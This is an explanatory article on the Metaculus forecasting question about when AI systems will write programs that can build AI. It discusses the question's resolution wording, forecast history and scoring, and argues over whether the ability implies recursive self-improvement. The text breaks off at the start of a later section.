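# The Metaculus question "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?"

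## What the question asks and how Metaculus works

"When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" is a forecasting question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probability forecasts, which the site combines and later scores. The answer will be the date when an AI system can first write software that can itself write an AI. People are interested in this date mostly because such a system might also be able to build a better version of itself.

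On Metaculus, a resolution criterion states what must be true before the site settles a question. This question requires an AI system that "could (if it chose to!) successfully comply" with a request for a general-purpose programming system. That programming system must be able to write, from scratch, "a deep-learning system capable of transcribing human speech". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A commenter with the username fergusq quoted this criterion in January 2026 in the comments on Colbourn (2026), *AI Risk timelines*, while arguing with Colbourn over which forecasts are informative about AI systems that do AI research.

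The criterion involves three pieces of software. The *first system* is the AI that gets the request. It has to produce the *builder*, a programming system that can take on programming jobs in general. The builder must be able to write the third program, the *speech recogniser*. In the title, the first "AIs" refers to the first system, "programs" to the builder, and the second "AIs" to the speech recogniser.

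To meet the criterion, an AI must write a program that can itself write a speech recogniser. Speech recognisers are not new, and this one presumably serves as a test because anyone can check its output by listening to the recording. Asking the AI to write the recogniser directly would only test whether it can write one kind of AI program. The case for caring about the question depends on the extra step of writing a programmer.

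### The argument behind the question

Metaculus questions come with a background text that gives forecasters some context, which for this question includes a short argument about self-improvement. If an AI can program well enough to design, to some specification, a system that can itself design other systems, it could presumably also design "upgrades or superior alternatives to itself". According to the argument, these upgrades would lead to recursive self-improvement, which could raise the AI's capability dramatically, and perhaps quickly.

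Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. An ordinary learning program, such as a chess program that plays millions of games against itself, gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs, and its progress usually slows down. By contrast, each system in a recursive process is better at designing AI systems than the one before, so the gains could compound. People who expect this to happen very fast call the result an intelligence explosion.

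The idea is much older than Metaculus. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good started from a machine that is superior at everything. The Metaculus background text starts from something much narrower, competence at programming, and so it needs the additional premise that a system able to build a builder could also improve on itself. (fergusq, writing under Colbourn's post, rejects that premise.)

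Some users treat the question as part of forecasting the lead-up to very powerful AI. In 2025, *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus collection that the user anestrandalvin moderates, listed it directly above a question on how many months would separate a weak form of artificial general intelligence from the first superintelligent AI. By then, the question about programs that program AIs had 627 forecasters and 74 comments.

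### Program-writing AI around 2016

A simpler companion question on Metaculus, *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), opened on 31 December 2016 and has since resolved with the answer 7 July 2021. The abilities of a leading program-writing AI at the time show why even this simpler version was a serious forecasting question.

*DeepCoder* (Balog and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learned to solve simple programming tasks. The user supplied a few examples of inputs with the correct outputs, rather than a description in words, and the system searched for a program that fitted every example. If the list 3, −2, −5 should give −8, −20, for instance, one program that works keeps only the negative numbers, multiplies each by four, sorts them and reverses the order.

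The task is difficult because the number of possible programs multiplies with every added line. DeepCoder first used a neural network to estimate, from the examples, how likely each operation in a small programming language was to appear in the solution. For instance, if the outputs are all negative multiples of four, "multiply by four" is a good guess. A conventional search then tried combinations of operations, starting with those the network scored as likely. The network wrote no code itself, but its estimates made the search roughly ten times faster or better on the tasks that Balog and colleagues tried.

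DeepCoder could solve problems about as hard as the simplest ones on programming-contest websites, with solutions a few lines long. In a March 2017 blog summary of the paper, the computer scientist Adrian Colyer wrote that machines still could not learn to write "any old program".

DeepCoder was far from being the kind of builder the criterion requires. Its language consisted of operations on whole numbers and lists of them, so it had no practical way to express a neural network, let alone train one on speech recordings. It also took examples rather than instructions, so no one could have given it the request that the first system has to satisfy.

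There was progress on a different part of the problem, though. The day before, Colyer had covered a paper on evolving image classifiers, in which a program searched for a good neural network so that people did not have to design one. Colyer remarked in passing that this opened the way to bootstrapping machine-learning systems as programmers bootstrap a compiler. (A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and programmers often use one version of a compiler to produce the next.) Colyer's remark is fairly close to the idea in the Metaculus background text. But human programmers still wrote the search program, and, as Colyer also pointed out, it worked inside one narrow domain.

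### How a date question works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. According to the site's *FAQ*, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Metaculus differs from a prediction market mainly in that forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares in an outcome.

A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single number, while a forecast on a date question is a curve over a range of dates. Forecasters use sliders to place a hump where the event seems most likely and to set its width. They can combine up to five humps with different weights, which is useful for someone who thinks the event will happen either within two years or not for decades. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. Some questions also let forecasters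 put probability after the last date in the range. For example, the range in Metaculus (2021), which asks when an AI program will make better Metaculus forecasts than humans do, runs almost to the year 2300, and the crowd put 2.7% after the end.

Metaculus combines users' individual curves into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It uses only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest ($n = 1$) to newest, and weights each in proportion to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. By default, it excludes bots' forecasts.

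Most readers see the forecast as three dates. The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. In 2025, when 626 people had forecast on this question, the site listed its three dates beside another user's question, in which LordNPython (2023) asked when a freely available AI would write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. The lower quartile for this question was 22 March 2026, the median was 4 April 2028, and the upper quartile was February 2033. The forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that the first system would exist by the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it would still not exist by the upper quartile. The forecast is skewed toward later dates, with about two years between the lower quartile and the median and nearly five between the median and the upper quartile.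 The median alone doesn't show this skew or how uncertain the forecasters were.

Under this weighting, if all 626 forecasts were still standing, the newest 33 or so would carry as much weight as the other 593 combined. A few dozen active users can therefore change the date substantially, and the total number of forecasters is a poor guide to how many people's views the current date reflects. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. This period is several years for a question that stays open for decades.

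Once the true date is known, the score for a date forecast depends on the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at that date, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. If one person's curve is three times as high there as another's, their log scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A tall, narrow hump therefore scores well if it is in the right place and very badly if it isn't. The rule is "proper", meaning that nobody can raise their expected score by reporting something other than their actual beliefs. The site averages scores over the whole life of the question, so an early forecast that turns out well scores higher than the same forecast made near the end.

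### Resolution and annulment

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means settling it with an official answer. For a question that begins with "when", the answer is the date on which the criterion was first met, even if conclusive evidence turns up later. This rule could matter here because the criterion concerns a system that *could* comply, and people may work out what a system could do only some time after its release. The official date would then be earlier than the date they found out.

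Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract between the site and its forecasters. Administrators may need to consult the background text in rare cases and on older questions, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. This question's background text includes an argument about self-improvement, but its criterion doesn't require any system to improve itself. Under a literal reading, a system that could produce a working AI-building program would satisfy the criterion, even if neither the system nor the program ever led to a better AI.

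Sometimes administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" or annul it instead of giving an answer. They resolve it as ambiguous when the facts are unclear. They did this with a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, because no clear evidence established whether at least a hundred had entered. They annul, or cancel, a question when the question itself is unclear but the facts are clear enough. Metaculus introduced annulment as a separate outcome in April 2023 and gives the example of a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition". The question did not define the word, which researchers use in several ways, and the answer depended on the definition.

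Metaculus has already annulled at least one date question about AI programming. LordNPython's question on programs of 50,000 lines opened in June 2023 and was annulled in June 2024, when its community prediction was July 2026. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so forecasters get no credit for being right on them.

Administrators can take the milder step of clarifying a question's wording while it is still open. They are reluctant to do so once many people have forecast, because a clarification that changes the meaning penalises those who reasonably read the original text another way.

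## What would satisfy the criterion

Metaculus treats the criterion like a contract, so the resolution date depends on what its words mean, and several of them are vague. Some AI system had very probably met a lenient reading of the criterion by early 2026, but the results published that spring fell well short of the strictest reading.

### The wording

The question resolves on the date when a suitable system "exists" and "could (if it chose to!)" comply with the request. Nobody needs to have made the request or seen the resulting speech recogniser, and a model that refuses such requests would still count if it could carry them out.

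An ability that nobody has demonstrated is hard to verify, and some other questions specify a procedure for doing so. One example is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which is on Metaculus and also has a copy on the prediction market Manifold. It can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The sentence that fergusq quoted includes no such procedure, so administrators would presumably have to infer the ability from results on related tasks.

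The sentence also does not specify how much help the first system may have. The request is one line long, but people who give AI systems large programming jobs often write detailed guidance and step in when the work stalls.

"General-purpose" describes the builder, so a program that can only write speech recognisers wouldn't count. But the criterion doesn't list the tasks the builder must handle or set a pass mark, so a small code model that handles easy tasks in many programming languages but fails at most harder ones is arguably general-purpose.

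"From scratch" describes how the builder writes the speech recogniser, not how the builder itself is made, so the first system could apparently start from someone else's published code model. Even for the recogniser, people use the phrase in different ways. In the programming tutorial *Hello Deep Learning*, "truly from scratch" means plain C++ without PyTorch or TensorFlow, the usual deep-learning libraries, but with ready-made libraries for matrices and images. Many people who train neural networks use deep-learning libraries and still say "from scratch", because the network starts with random weights rather than trained ones. fergusq suggests that some forecasters take the phrase to mean that the AI must design the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) anew.

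The builder will also probably have seen many speech-recognition scripts during its own training, so it may be unclear whether it wrote its recogniser "from scratch". A similar problem came up when people tried to score a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones, one of which involved a system "given only" certain information. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, one participant argued that this phrase limits what the system receives when someone sets it a task, not what it was trained on, so OpenAI's code model Codex could pass. By the same logic, a builder that learned from other people's scripts could still meet the "from scratch" requirement.

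The quoted sentence sets no level of accuracy for the transcription. By contrast, the 2017 terms of Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a word accuracy score comparable to that of professional human translators?* required a score of 45 for English–French translation on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The score had to come from a credible research paper and a test text comparable to earlier ones. Even with a written standard, people can disagree about whether it has been met if it is as vague as "as well as the typical human". One of the people scoring the 2016 survey planned to count its speech-transcription milestone as not yet reached, while another thought AI was already better than the typical person, if not the best transcribers. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dated the same milestone to 2022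 but called such judgements "hard and subjective". With no standard at all, a speech recogniser that gets most words right in clear recordings would seem to be enough.

The Metaculus criterion also sets no limit on computation and doesn't require that anything be new or that any system surpass the one that made it. The builder could be much worse at programming than the first system, and the recogniser could be mediocre. By contrast, Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires a single AI system to modify itself three times in a row without human help, gaining at least 5% on a standard benchmark each time.

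### The weak reading: a standard code model and a standard script

On the weak reading, each link only has to work. For example, the first system trains an ordinary code model on public data. Someone asks that model for a speech recogniser, and it writes a standard training script. The script trains a standard network on public recordings with transcripts, and the trained network can transcribe speech.

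fergusq, in the comments under Colbourn's post, argues that this is already possible. By fergusq's account, the script takes fewer than a hundred lines, the recordings are available on Hugging Face (a site where people share models and datasets), and any modern coding model can write the code. Adding the builder means repeating the procedure with standard datasets for training language models and code models. This requires an enormous amount of computing power, which puts it out of most people's reach, but the criterion doesn't mention cost. fergusq also reports that people in the question's own comment section were arguing that some system had already met the condition.

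Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) built a code-generating language model that could modify its own source code, so a program that writes AI code existed by 2022. But humans built that model. To satisfy the Metaculus question, an AI has to build such a program.

The best evidence on this first step comes from tests of agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. *Automating AI Research*, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects several of these tests. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model already trained on large amounts of text, and must train it further to score as high as possible on a particular benchmark. One of these benchmarks is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so part of the test is close to asking the agent to build a programming system. As of April 2026, the models trained by the best agents averaged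 25% to 28% across all the benchmarks, while the versions professional researchers had trained from the same starting models averaged 51%.

On the weak reading, that gap doesn't matter much, because an inferior code model is still a code model. A bigger concern is that the agents started from models other people had made. This seems allowed, since "from scratch" applies only to the recogniser, but someone who takes "build me" to mean building everything would disagree.

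Agents have also become much better at producing complete machine-learning systems. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past contests from the data-science site Kaggle, in areas including language, images and signal processing. The top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. This supports fergusq's claim that strong coding models can write a speech recogniser. It is weaker evidence that the builder could write one, because the builder would be a small model trained by an agent. Still, a standard speech-recognition script is easy to write and very common, and the weak reading has no other demanding step.

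None of these tests ran the whole process from the request to a transcript. But the criterion doesn't require a demonstration, and each step looks well within reach of the systems of early 2026. If administrators adopted the weak reading, they would have to work out when a system first had the ability, and the official date could easily be 2025 or earlier.

### The middle reading: an independent, capable programmer

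The first system could comply with the request even more easily by writing a few lines of code that pass every programming job back to it. The result would look like a general-purpose programmer and could produce a speech recogniser, but the first system would do all the programming.

The middle reading rules this out. The builder must be a capable general programmer in its own right, and it can't simply call the first system. The recogniser can still be a standard one. In practice, the first system would have to produce a good code model together with the software that lets it run programs, read error messages and fix its mistakes. (A strict reader would also have to exclude downloading another company's finished code model and putting a new name on it, which doesn't involve calling the first system either.)

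Much of this is ordinary software engineering, and agents had become very good at some kinds of it by early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. Agents working almost on their own completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, the agents' program had beaten or nearly beaten a large commercial product in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, the result was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

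This was possible because the agents could easily check their own work. They wrote a set of tests, ran them, fixed whatever failed and repeated this many times, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. A speech recogniser suits this approach because an agent can compare its output with existing transcripts of the recordings. Much of the software around a code model suits it too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that most software projects that take many months seem to consist of tasks that take a few weeks each, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size.

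The agents in the experiments also had more help than the one-line request in the criterion. A person spent one or two hours writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and later had to remind the agents to keep going, stick to the priorities and clean up their code. It is unclear whether that counts as the AI complying with the request.

Training the code model is harder to check. An agent can test a small program in seconds, but may need an expensive training run to find out whether a change to a large model's training helped. For this reason, Redwood Research excludes many parts of full-scale training from the easily checked category. The PostTrainBench gap also matters more here, since those agents got only about half the improvement that human researchers got from the same models.

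Progress on the code that runs the training has been faster. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. According to Clark, Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This shows that AI systems can be very effective at improving training code, though they started from a working program and the speed was easy to measure.

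Clark didn't expect an AI system to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026, but he thought an example might appear within a year or two, probably with a model well behind the best ones. The middle reading is less demanding than training a successor, because the builder can be weaker than the first system. The evidence up to April 2026 makes it plausible that some system could have met this reading with a modest builder. It doesn't show that a system could have produced a builder people would readily call a capable programmer, and it's unclear from the criterion whether a modest builder is enough.

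### The strong reading: a new architecture

On the strong reading, the builder has to design a new kind of network for the speech recogniser, so the first system must produce a builder that can design architectures as well as write code. The resulting recogniser must also work.

fergusq considers this a much more reasonable interpretation, since a system of this kind could help with research on new architectures. The question's background text gives it some support because it talks about systems that "design" other systems. The criterion itself only says "write".

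However, newness alone is very easy to achieve. As fergusq points out, any modern coding model can make up a random architecture that runs but performs badly. Automated searches for new networks, such as the work on evolving image classifiers, are also old by the field's standards. The strong reading is much harder to satisfy than the others only if the new architecture has to be good, perhaps better than the standard ones for speech. The criterion doesn't require this, so anyone who adopts the strong reading has to supply their own standard.

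The results from early 2026 give this reading the least support. Redwood Research also gave agents a difficult AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents made somewhere between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress by the standard of a strong human professional. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Clark, who is optimistic about automated AI engineering, likewise thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas of the kind behind the transformer, the architecture that most current language models use. Designing a decent variation on a known speech network is a much smaller task than inventing the transformer, but the builder would have to manage it without the first system's help. (The evidence on open-ended AI research bears on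 self-improvement as well, and a later section covers it.)

### Whether Metaculus has ruled

Metaculus had apparently not resolved the question by June 2026. *Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software*, which is probably the same question under a shorter title, still had a live forecast and no resolution date then. It appeared in a conditional pair, in which users forecast the date once assuming that the United States would restrict computing power before 2026 and once assuming that it wouldn't. The restriction didn't happen, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and left the second open. Metaculus does this routinely with conditional pairs, and it wasn't ruling on what the criterion means.

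Without a ruling, a forecaster has to predict both what AI systems will be able to do and which reading the administrators will choose. Someone who thinks the weak reading is correct, and that a system met it long ago, may still forecast a later date because the question remains open. fergusq concludes that the question "as a whole doesn't really forecast anything", since forecasters seem to be answering different questions. This goes a bit far, because all three readings depend on progress in the same skills, but the median can't be read as a date for any one reading.

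### Wording problems in other questions

LordNPython's question on 50,000-line programs had similar weaknesses. Its title doesn't specify how well a program has to work or whether padding counts towards the 50,000 lines. The question had 38 forecasters when Metaculus annulled it in June 2024. Metaculus also annulled the question on when an AI program would make better forecasts than humans, which had 185 forecasters and 97 comments.

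A more precise Metaculus question, from 2025, is when an AI will score at least 1.5 on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours. This is much easier to settle, but the answer would be weaker evidence of whether AI can build AI in general, because it covers only the benchmark's tasks.

Forecasters can have trouble scoring even their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits a January prediction that AIs wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided within months that the prediction had failed, but then found that the result was "a bit more ambiguous" than it had first seemed.

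In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected questions that were ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. An expert checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that 3 needed annulling. If every possible annulment rate is treated as equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is $(3+1)/(100+2)$, or about 4%. The historical annulment rate on Metaculus is about 8%.

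The comparison isn't strong evidence that the automated questions are better. With only 100 questions checked, the 95% interval for their failure rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Bosse and colleagues asked outside forecasters to judge 149 of the questions, and the forecasters rejected 12, also about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The automated questions were also much easier to word than one about programs that program AIs. They covered events due within about three months. Three needed annulling, all because a data source was unavailable and not because people disagreed about what a phrase like "general-purpose" or "from scratch" meant.

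## How the forecast has moved

The community prediction was April 2028 in every dated copy from 2025. The median of 4 April 2028 shown beside LordNPython's question came from 626 forecasters and dates from November 2025 at the latest. The Metaculus collection *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 24 April 2028, from 627 forecasters, in both August and October. The extra forecaster suggests that 24 April is the newer figure, but the two pages may not update at the same time, and the 20-day difference is too small to matter.

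No readings of the main forecast from before 2025 or from 2026 have been found, so it is unclear how forecasters reacted to Codex in 2021, ChatGPT in 2022 or the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

The closest thing to a longer record is Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, a conditional pair that probably covers this question under its shorter title. In December 2024, its median was 21 February 2031, with quartiles in January 2027 and March 2040. Those dates belong to one of the pair's two branches, but it isn't clear which. By June 2026, the median was 10 April 2027 without the restriction and 13 July 2028 with it. The median therefore moved earlier by nearly four years if the 2024 dates came from the branch without the restriction, or by a little over two and a half years if they came from the branch with it.

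The shift is large, but a few people could have caused all of it. Only 12 people had forecast on the pair by June 2026, and the site's weighting gives the newest four of 12 forecasts nearly 60% of the weight. The shift would also be hard to attribute to any one AI model, because the only two readings are 18 months apart.

The figure of 10 April 2027 is still informative because the United States didn't impose the restriction, so this branch is now effectively an ordinary forecast of the date. It is about a year earlier than the main forecast made in 2025. However, the main forecast combined more than 600 people's views and may not have moved the same way.

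### How waiting changes a forecast

A date forecast should change as time passes, sometimes by a surprising amount, even if people learn only that the event hasn't happened yet.

The forecast with a median of 4 April 2028 had a lower quartile of 22 March 2026, so it put 25% of its probability before the lower quartile and another 25% on the 744 days between the two dates. If the probability is spread evenly over those days, the 259 days to 6 December 2026 hold about 9%, which brings the chance that a suitable system exists by then to about 34%.

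Now suppose that forecasters find out on that day that no such system exists. They should remove the 34% and scale up the remaining probability until it adds up to 100%. If $F(t)$ is the original chance that the event happens by date $t$, and $s$ is 6 December 2026, the new chance is

$$\frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

This equals one half when $F(t) = (1 + 0.34)/2$, or about 67%. The original forecast has a median of April 2028 and an upper quartile of February 2033, and it reaches 67% roughly two thirds of the way between them, so the new median is around mid-2031. The old median is close to the new lower quartile.

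The median moves more than three years later solely because the event had not happened by December 2026. The mid-2031 date assumes that probability is spread evenly between one quartile and the next. The original forecast puts about 12% a year between the lower quartile and the median but only about 5% a year between the median and the upper quartile. The yearly probability is probably still falling within that second period, which would make the new median slightly earlier. Without the assumption of an even spread, the new median could be anywhere between April 2028 and February 2033.

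### Why an open question doesn't rule out early dates

In practice, this update is complicated because Metaculus can backdate its answer, and the question might still be open after a suitable system exists. Someone who thinks a standard code model and a standard script are enough, and that an AI could produce both in 2025, should keep some probability on 2025 until Metaculus rules otherwise.

This makes the median sensitive to beliefs that have nothing to do with technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that administrators will accept the lenient reading and choose a date in 2025. The other 70% goes to a stricter reading, with dates spread over the following decades. The forecaster's overall median is the date by which the stricter reading alone has a 29% chance of being met, since $(0.5 - 0.3)/0.7 \approx 0.29$. If the forecaster raises the 30% to 40% without changing their views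 about what AI can do, the median moves earlier, to the date by which the stricter reading has a 17% chance of being met. If they raise it above 50%, the median jumps to 2025.

The published dates don't show how much of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed. But another forecast suggests that many people weren't using the lenient reading. Next to the same question by LordNPython, the site showed a 95% chance that an AI would be able to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The forecast for programs that program AIs gives only about 59% by the same date, if probability is again spread evenly between the quartiles.

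An AI that can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug should also be able to write standard training scripts, which are much shorter. So if all the forecasters had adopted the lenient reading, the two probabilities should have been closer together. The gap could also come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, or from forecasts that people never updated. Still, it would be odd to read a 41% chance of missing 2030 as doubt about whether an AI could write a standard speech-recognition script by then.

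### The forecast for general AI

The forecast history is better documented for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In February 2025, it had 1,499 forecasters and a median of 4 April 2030, with quartiles in October 2026 and April 2038. By June 2026, it had about 1,900 forecasters and a median of February 2033, with quartiles in March 2029 and June 2041. Over those 16 months, the median moved nearly three years later, even though AI systems became much better at programming.

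Most of the change may be due to time passing without general AI arriving, rather than to forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI progress. The forecast of February 2025 gave a 25% chance of general AI by 10 October 2026. If that probability is spread evenly over the intervening months, about 20% of the total probability fell before 20 June 2026. The calculation from the previous example then gives a new median of mid-2033, slightly later than the actual median.

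Assuming the probability was spread evenly over time probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to put less probability on the next few months than on the months after. If only 10% of the probability had been on dates that have since passed, the new median would be late 2031, which still accounts for more than half of the observed shift. So forecasters could have kept much the same view of how hard general AI is while their median moved years later.

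The median forecast for general AI has also moved by months within a few weeks. On 26 February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page in *Metaculus Question*, on the AI reference site Longterm Wiki. By 15 March it was seven months earlier, at September 2032, according to a copy in the same site's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The question had about 1,800 forecasters, and by June its median was back in 2033. The 20-day difference between two readings of the forecast for programs that program AIs is small by comparison.

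The two forecasts need not move together. To count as general AI, a system must be able to assemble a detailed model car when connected to suitable robotic equipment. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges trying to expose it exchange text, images and audio with it and with humans. An AI could become an excellent programmer without getting much better at assembling the model car, so the general-AI forecast might move later while the chance of an AI-building program by any given date goes up.

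### A companion question with an answer

The simpler question from 2016, *When will programs write programs for us?*, has resolved, so its forecast can be compared with the outcome. According to Metaculus, 170 people forecast on it, and their final median was 16 November 2026, with quartiles of 27 March 2023 and July 2032. The official answer is 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median and about 20 months before the lower quartile.

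The official answer is only a date, with no system named. Codex is probably the reason for that date, because OpenAI published its paper on Codex in July 2021.

The miss was less bad than it looks. The question closed to new forecasts on 1 January 2020, so nobody could update on events in the 18 months before the resolution date. The final forecast also gave a 25% chance to dates before 27 March 2023, and even a well-calibrated crowd should see outcomes in that range fairly often. The crowd's baseline score was 9.3, slightly better than the zero it would have scored by spreading probability evenly over the question's scale.

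The earlier surprise doesn't show that the forecast for programs that program AIs is also too late. It involved only one question, and the people forecasting in 2025 had already seen Codex and what came after it. They may well have corrected for the surprise, or overcorrected.

### The crowd's record on AI

In 2021, Metaculus had 41 date questions about AI, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven events happened before the crowd's median date, five of them before the lower quartile. The comparison uses forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers became obvious. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the crowd expected AI progress to be too slow.

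Early results are skewed because only early events can show up quickly. Suppose a site asks 40 questions about events that might happen over the next 50 years, and its forecasts are reasonable. After five years, most of the resolved questions will be ones where the event came early. The late ones are still open, so they aren't counted yet.

One way around this is to include the open questions and ask how many of the 41 the crowd had expected to resolve by then:

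| Chance the crowd gave to resolution by 2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even if each chance was at the bottom of its range, the crowd expected nearly six of the first 11 questions in the table to resolve, and only four did. So the apparent tendency to forecast too late disappears, and there is a slight hint that the crowd forecasts too early. But the numbers are very small. Commenters on one of the five questions in the top row say it should already have resolved, and counting it would remove most of the difference. The 30 questions in the bottom row don't help much, because a chance "below 25%" could be 20% or practically zero.

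Yes-or-no questions also gave some evidence that the crowd expected too much. For 41 developments with deadlines, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen in time, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be only about 2.5%. But they weren't, since a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once, so this is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests.

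The crowd's clearer problem was that its forecasts were much too narrow. Of 16 resolved questions that asked for a number, only two had answers between the forecast's quartiles, where about eight should have fallen. The crowd didn't lean in either direction, since eight answers came out on the side of faster or less safe AI development than it forecast and eight on the other side. If it was equally overconfident about programs that program AIs, the period from March 2026 to February 2033 is too short to hold half of the probability.

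Metaculus published a more favourable assessment of its AI forecasts in 2023. It covered 88 resolved questions with answers on a continuous scale, such as dates and amounts. The community prediction had an average error score of 0.096 on these questions, where lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over each question's range would have scored 0.172. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to luck.

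To calculate the score, Metaculus first rescales a question's range to run from 0 to 1. It then treats the forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each point on the range: will the answer be at or below this point? For each point, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the truth (1 for yes and 0 for no) and squares it. The score is the average over the whole range,

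$$\int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $o$ is the actual answer and the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}$ equals 1 if the answer is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. If someone puts all of their probability on a single point, the score is simply the distance between that point and the answer. A score of 0.096 is therefore as good as a single confident guess that misses by just under a tenth of the range.

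A tenth of the range is ten years on a question that spans a century on a linear scale, and less on a question with a shorter range. The average also mixes subjects as different as funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warned that good results across all of them don't guarantee accuracy on any particular question.

This error score also penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic score that forecasters on the site receive, because it can never be worse than 1, while the logarithmic score has no such limit. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the 2023 analysis, said in its comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. This fits the earlier finding about narrow ranges.

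Both sets of results are several years old, and neither includes forecasts from people who had seen the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. Many long-range questions were still open, so nobody could yet tell how far off those forecasts were. The results give a decent reason to think the published quartiles are too close together, but hardly any reason to move the median for programs that program AIs either way.

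## Whether this ability leads to self-improvement

The criterion doesn't require self-improvement. However, by late 2026 AI systems were probably making AI research substantially faster, though they were still poor at inventing new methods.

### The exchange between Colbourn and fergusq

In January 2026, Colbourn argued that there was a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year, and linked to forecasts that included Metaculus' questions about general AI. fergusq replied that nothing in those questions implied danger. Colbourn then added the missing step to the post, writing that AGI would automate AI development and rapidly improve itself until it became a superintelligence. Colbourn expects a superintelligence to be lethal.

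fergusq still disagreed, because the questions don't test for any ability to do AI research. The easier of the two Metaculus questions on general AI, for example, requires a system to pass a form of the Turing test, solve some language puzzles, answer school mathematics questions and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. fergusq thought that someone could train one neural network on these four tasks and get a system that was no good at anything else. Colbourn eventually accepted this point about the wording, but noted that nobody seemed to be building such a system.

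Colbourn then asked what a better test would be, and suggested the ability to do AI research as well as the top people at AI companies. Colbourn also worried that by the time a system passed this test, it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe. fergusq agreed that people who care about automated research should forecast it directly, and thought a good criterion would require significant, measurable breakthroughs. Writing one would take a lot of work, and fergusq cited the Metaculus question as an example of how easily an attempt can go wrong.

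### From programming to an intelligence explosion

The question's background text goes from programming ability to recursive self-improvement in a single sentence. The inference has at least four steps:

1. An AI can build another AI system to a specification, such as a known type of network trained in a known way.
2. It can also design an AI system when nobody has specified how that system should work.
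3. The system it designs is better than it is.
4. The gains continue over many rounds, even though ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power.

The background text's argument has some merit. AI systems consist largely of code and the results of running it, so an AI that is very good at programming AI systems has many of the practical skills needed to work on its own successor.

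fergusq objects that a system could meet the criterion just by building to a specification. Following a known design doesn't require any ability to come up with designs, and a new design is usually worse than the established ones. As a point of logic, this seems right, at least on the lenient reading of the criterion.

However, an AI can sometimes produce a better system without a new design. Models usually improve when developers train them with more data and computing power, so an AI that could only follow standard methods might still produce a successor better than itself if it had enough chips. But the improvement would come from the extra chips, and the successor would need even more chips to repeat it. An intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips requires AI systems to find better methods or make existing ones more efficient.

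### Research tasks that people specify

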